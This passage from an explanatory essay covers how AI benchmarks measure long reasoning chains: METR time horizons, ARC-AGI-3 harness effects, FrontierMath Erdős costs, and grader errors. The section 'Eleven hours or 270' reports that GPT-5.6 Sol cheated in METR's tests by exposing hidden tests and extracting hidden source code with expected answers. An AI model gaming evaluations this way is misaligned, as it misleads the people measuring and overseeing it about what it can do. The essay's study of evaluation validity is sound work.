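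Repeating one task under different conditions could separate these explanations. The same model could translate the same program several times, with test results arriving immediately in some runs and a day late in others. In a third set of runs, the agents could learn only whether the whole suite had passed, with no list of failures. If the delay hurt performance more, the speed of checking would matter most, whereas if the missing list hurt more, the agents would mainly need to know how close they are and what is still wrong. Either result would be better evidence about biology than the enzyme case, because biologists often have to work with results that arrive slowly and don't show clearly what went wrong.

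## What can benchmarks measure about long chains?

Sumner's agents and the research agents differed in model, budget and supervision, so their results can't show which difference mattered. A benchmark removes some of these differences by giving every model the same tasks and scoring them the same way. But the score still depends on things other than the model's ability, such as how the harness stores earlier work, how large a budget the model gets, and how the grader treats unfinished or dishonest work.

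### Right answers and valid chains

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. Each question is multiple-choice or has a short answer, so a program can grade it. A quick internet search won't find the answers. GPQA is a similar test with graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

A right answer on such a test can come from an invalid chain, as with the two cancelling errors in the addition. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. A right answer can also be a guess. A model that works out 40 percent of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest scores 55 percent on average, and more than a quarter of its right answers are guesses.

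A question with a short answer may still need a chain of steps. For example, how many zeros are there at the end of 1,000!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000? Each zero needs a factor of 2 and a factor of 5, and the 5s are scarcer, so counting the 5s is enough. There are 200 multiples of 5, 40 multiples of 25 that each supply a second 5, 8 multiples of 125 that supply a third, and one multiple of 625 that supplies a fourth, which gives a total of 249 zeros.

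A model that has seen this question before can recall 249. Asking about 3,780! (944 zeros) makes recall unlikely and leaves the method unchanged. Whether a question tests a chain therefore depends much more on the question and what the model has already seen than on the form of the answer. LongCoT, for example, also grades final answers. Final-answer scores don't measure how long the chain was.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

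Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, which measures the length of a task by the time people need for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, because √(1 × 4) = 2. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
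2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80 percent.

One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the formula gives one half. It gives 80 percent where (t ÷ h)ᵇ is one quarter. With b = 1, the 80 percent horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, and with b = 0.6 it is only about a tenth.

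Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 percent horizon rose by less than half. A headline about "12-hour tasks" is therefore a poor guide to how much work one can hand over without checking it. The intervals are also so wide that the order of the three models is uncertain.

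### What the horizon leaves out

METR's idea of a long task is close to a chain. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

Human time still doesn't measure the number of steps. Four hours might go into 200 routine edits or into finding one trick. The results for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, suggest that this difference between tasks matters. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on every task had been one half, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on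 only 1 task in 64.

So GPT-5's failures weren't mainly random slips, because it would then have succeeded occasionally. On the tasks it always failed, it probably lacked a building block, kept choosing the wrong plan, or made the same mistake each time. A two-hour horizon doesn't show which of these was the cause.

Equal ratios of human time may not mean equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without making that assumption. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

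The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since METR's averages include only the people who finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The trend is therefore more robust than any single horizon, unless the people who tried the harder tasks were also more skilled, which the analysis couldn't test.

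### Eleven hours or 270

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50 percent horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave a horizon of more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave a horizon of 71 hours, but it left several of the most informative long tasks without data, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

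A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose that in ten attempts at long tasks, a model succeeds honestly in three, cheats in three and fails in four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if it counts as success, and 43 percent if we discard the attempts where it cheated. We want to know how often the model would have succeeded if it hadn't been able to cheat. The 30 percent figure is right if it would have failed all three of those attempts, and the 60 percent figure is right if it would have succeeded in all three.

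METR considers none of its three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, but METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review. The episode also shows a difficulty specific to testing search, which is that a model good at finding a sequence of actions that passes a check may find one the test's designers didn't intend.

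Even without cheating, the measurements were becoming less reliable. METR (2026) had noted in March that its results depend more on the method of analysis as models approach the limit of its tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. METR states on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Longer tasks and real ones

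METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are much longer and some are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

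OpenAI has measured its agents on the company's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running the models.

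Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. The chart probably does overstate it, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, but the size of the gap is less clear. METR times people who are new to a task, and says someone who knows the project would be faster. OpenAI's estimates probably assume a researcher who knows the code, so a three-hour task at OpenAI might count as a much longer one on METR's scale.

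### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). This makes the benchmark a good test of search, and its games are hard to solve from memory.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of about $19,000. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so that the model can continue them.

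In a game with unknown rules, for example, a model might notice that red blocks move twice as far as blue ones but not write it down, because it doesn't yet know that the fact is important. Twenty moves later, it has to discover the rule again.

Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

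TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness. Sol also does better with more memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which Sol solved all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

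The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do. The 62.7 percent score doesn't show the limit of Astra's ability to plan, because the harness lowered it by discarding information.

### What $300 buys

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose them because a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model had one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

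Astra narrowly missed a third problem, which asks for n whole numbers such that no two different selections of them have the same sum, with the largest number as small as possible. For n = 4, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra found a disproof in the benchmark run, but it cost $405.

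Astra could exceed the limit only because of a pricing mistake. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and didn't count the disproof. But when Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 left, so Astra may have paced its work differently than it would have with the correct figure.

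They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The score of 2 out of 68 therefore measures Astra's performance with $300 and one attempt per problem. With more money and more attempts, Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run.

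As with GPT-5, a single percentage hides how much the problems differ. Astra scored 3 percent, yet it solved two of the problems in every attempt. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. Astra can apparently reach the same goal by more than one chain.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which used a different model and didn't follow the benchmark's rules, so the 17 can't be compared with Astra's score of 2.

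### Credit for unfinished chains

The four models that scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős may differ a lot, but the benchmark can't rank them because it gives no credit for partial proofs. It also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though mathematicians would often regard that as settling the matter.

Partial credit would distinguish these models, but it is hard to award sensibly. Computer-use tests such as OSWorld 2.0, in which an agent carries out tasks in ordinary software, have the same problem. If the task is to book a hotel room, the grader might check the dates, name, address, room type and payment. An agent that gets only the dates wrong passes four of the five checks, but the booking is useless. An agent that stops after entering the right dates passes only one, though a person could finish its work.

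The number of correct steps before the first error is often a more useful measure of a chain. An agent that starts by entering the wrong dates then scores zero, even if it fills in the rest correctly. This measure works only if the steps have a natural order, and it penalizes an agent that would have noticed its mistake and gone back. A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by reporting complete successes and partial credit separately, since averaging them would hide whether the agent ever finishes.

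### When the grader is wrong

In SWE-bench Verified, models repair reported faults in real software, and tests grade the repairs. In February, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test may require a function name that the task never mentions.

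That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that repaired every fault correctly might score only 84 percent. To do much better, it would have to guess what the faulty tests expect or remember the original repairs. The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect better memory rather than better programming.

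Graders can also accept wrong answers. HorizonMath, a benchmark of open problems, accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a reference number to high precision. But two numbers can match closely without being equal, as e raised to the power π√163 and the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 do to twelve decimal places. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, HorizonMath itself treats accepted formulas as conjectures. Epoch's own earlier benchmark of open problems had the opposite fault. Two of its problems were removed in July because their checking programs didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

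Lean avoids most such errors. FrontierMath Erdős also guards against cheating by checking each proof in a separate environment that the model can't alter. But Lean makes the chain longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that OpenAI's unit distance proof took 18 pages in English, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. This was mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the English proof could cite. A model that fails on this benchmark may have found no proof, or found one that would have taken too much work to formalize.

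### Has the model seen the answer?

The simplest way to rule out memorized solutions is to use questions whose solutions nobody has published. First Proof, which began in February 2026, takes its questions from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had found short proofs but had never put them online. Unlike an open conjecture, such a question certainly has a solution, and somebody knows roughly how hard it is.

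In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten problems. Two or three of the thirty expert referees reviewed each of the 39 submissions without knowing its source. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This rate is much higher than Astra's 3 percent on the Erdős problems, but the ten problems were chosen to have short proofs, the answers were in ordinary language, and a problem counted if any of the four systems passed.

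Secrecy only prevents a model from memorizing the exact proof. The method may still be close to one in a published paper, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range between copying a solution and recombining known results in a way that counts as research. For compositional search, we want the model to have seen those known results, because it needs them as building blocks. But nobody can say exactly when a model knows only the building blocks and when it already knows how to combine them.

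First Proof can also use its questions only once, because the answers may enter later models' training data. Every new round needs referees again. Epoch plans to keep using its Erdős problems by removing those solved before a model's training data ended. The remaining set will shrink and consist increasingly of problems that earlier models couldn't solve.

### An experiment that isolates composition

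None of these benchmarks can show whether a model failed because of its building blocks, its choice of steps or its execution. An experiment could separate these causes by using a task simple enough to control completely.

The designers could write 20 small functions that change a string of letters, as Yuan and colleagues did, but not tell the model which ones to apply. The model would get a starting string and a target string and have to find a sequence of functions that turns the first into the second. There are 160,000 possible sequences of four functions and about 26 billion of eight. A program can check any proposed answer, and since the functions are new, no model can have seen the solutions.

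**Building blocks.** The model first has to apply each function on its own, to strings like those in the chains. Even after 300 trials without a mistake, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, which is enough to ruin most chains of 100 steps. To rule out error rates above 0.1 percent, the experimenters need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

**Length and checking.** Every chain length should appear with every kind of help:

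- no tool at all
- a tool that says whether a complete sequence reaches the target
- a tool that applies one function and shows the result
- a tool that also gives the number of steps still needed.

The model can use the tool that applies a function to check its execution, and the one that counts the remaining steps to track its progress. In another condition, the model gets the correct sequence and only has to carry it out. The designers would also have to look for shortcuts, because a target built with eight functions might be reachable with three.

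All conditions need the same token limit, and tool calls have to count towards it. Otherwise a model with a checker may do better just because it gets more compute. Long chains need more tokens than short ones, so the experiment should run at several token limits.

Benchmark results should include every attempt and list crashes and cheating separately, so that readers can see how much the score depends on how each is counted.

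Two models that apply every function with 99 percent accuracy would both complete about 72 percent of 32-step chains when given the sequence, as the formula pⁿ predicts. If one model can find the sequence itself in half of the problems and the other in a tenth, the difference must come from how they search. If the weaker model catches up with ten times the budget, it may only need more time. If the gap remains, or if only the progress signal closes it, the models differ in how they choose their steps.

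Several existing tests meet some of these requirements. Hosseini and colleagues measured each half of their paired problems separately, and Yuan's team also varied the length, but both told the model which steps to take and in what order. The look-up tasks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* vary the number of hops but don't allow tools or written reasoning. FrontierMath Erdős comes closest on the other requirements, with real search, a reliable checker, a fixed budget and a result for every problem, but it doesn't test the building blocks or vary the length.

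Epoch could add a version of the first test with fairly little effort. Astra's Lean proofs consist of lemmas, and researchers could give these one at a time to GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved none of the 68 problems. If Sol can't prove some of the lemmas, it lacks building blocks. If it proves them all, it was able to carry out the steps but failed to find or assemble them. The list of lemmas would be a large hint, though. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.
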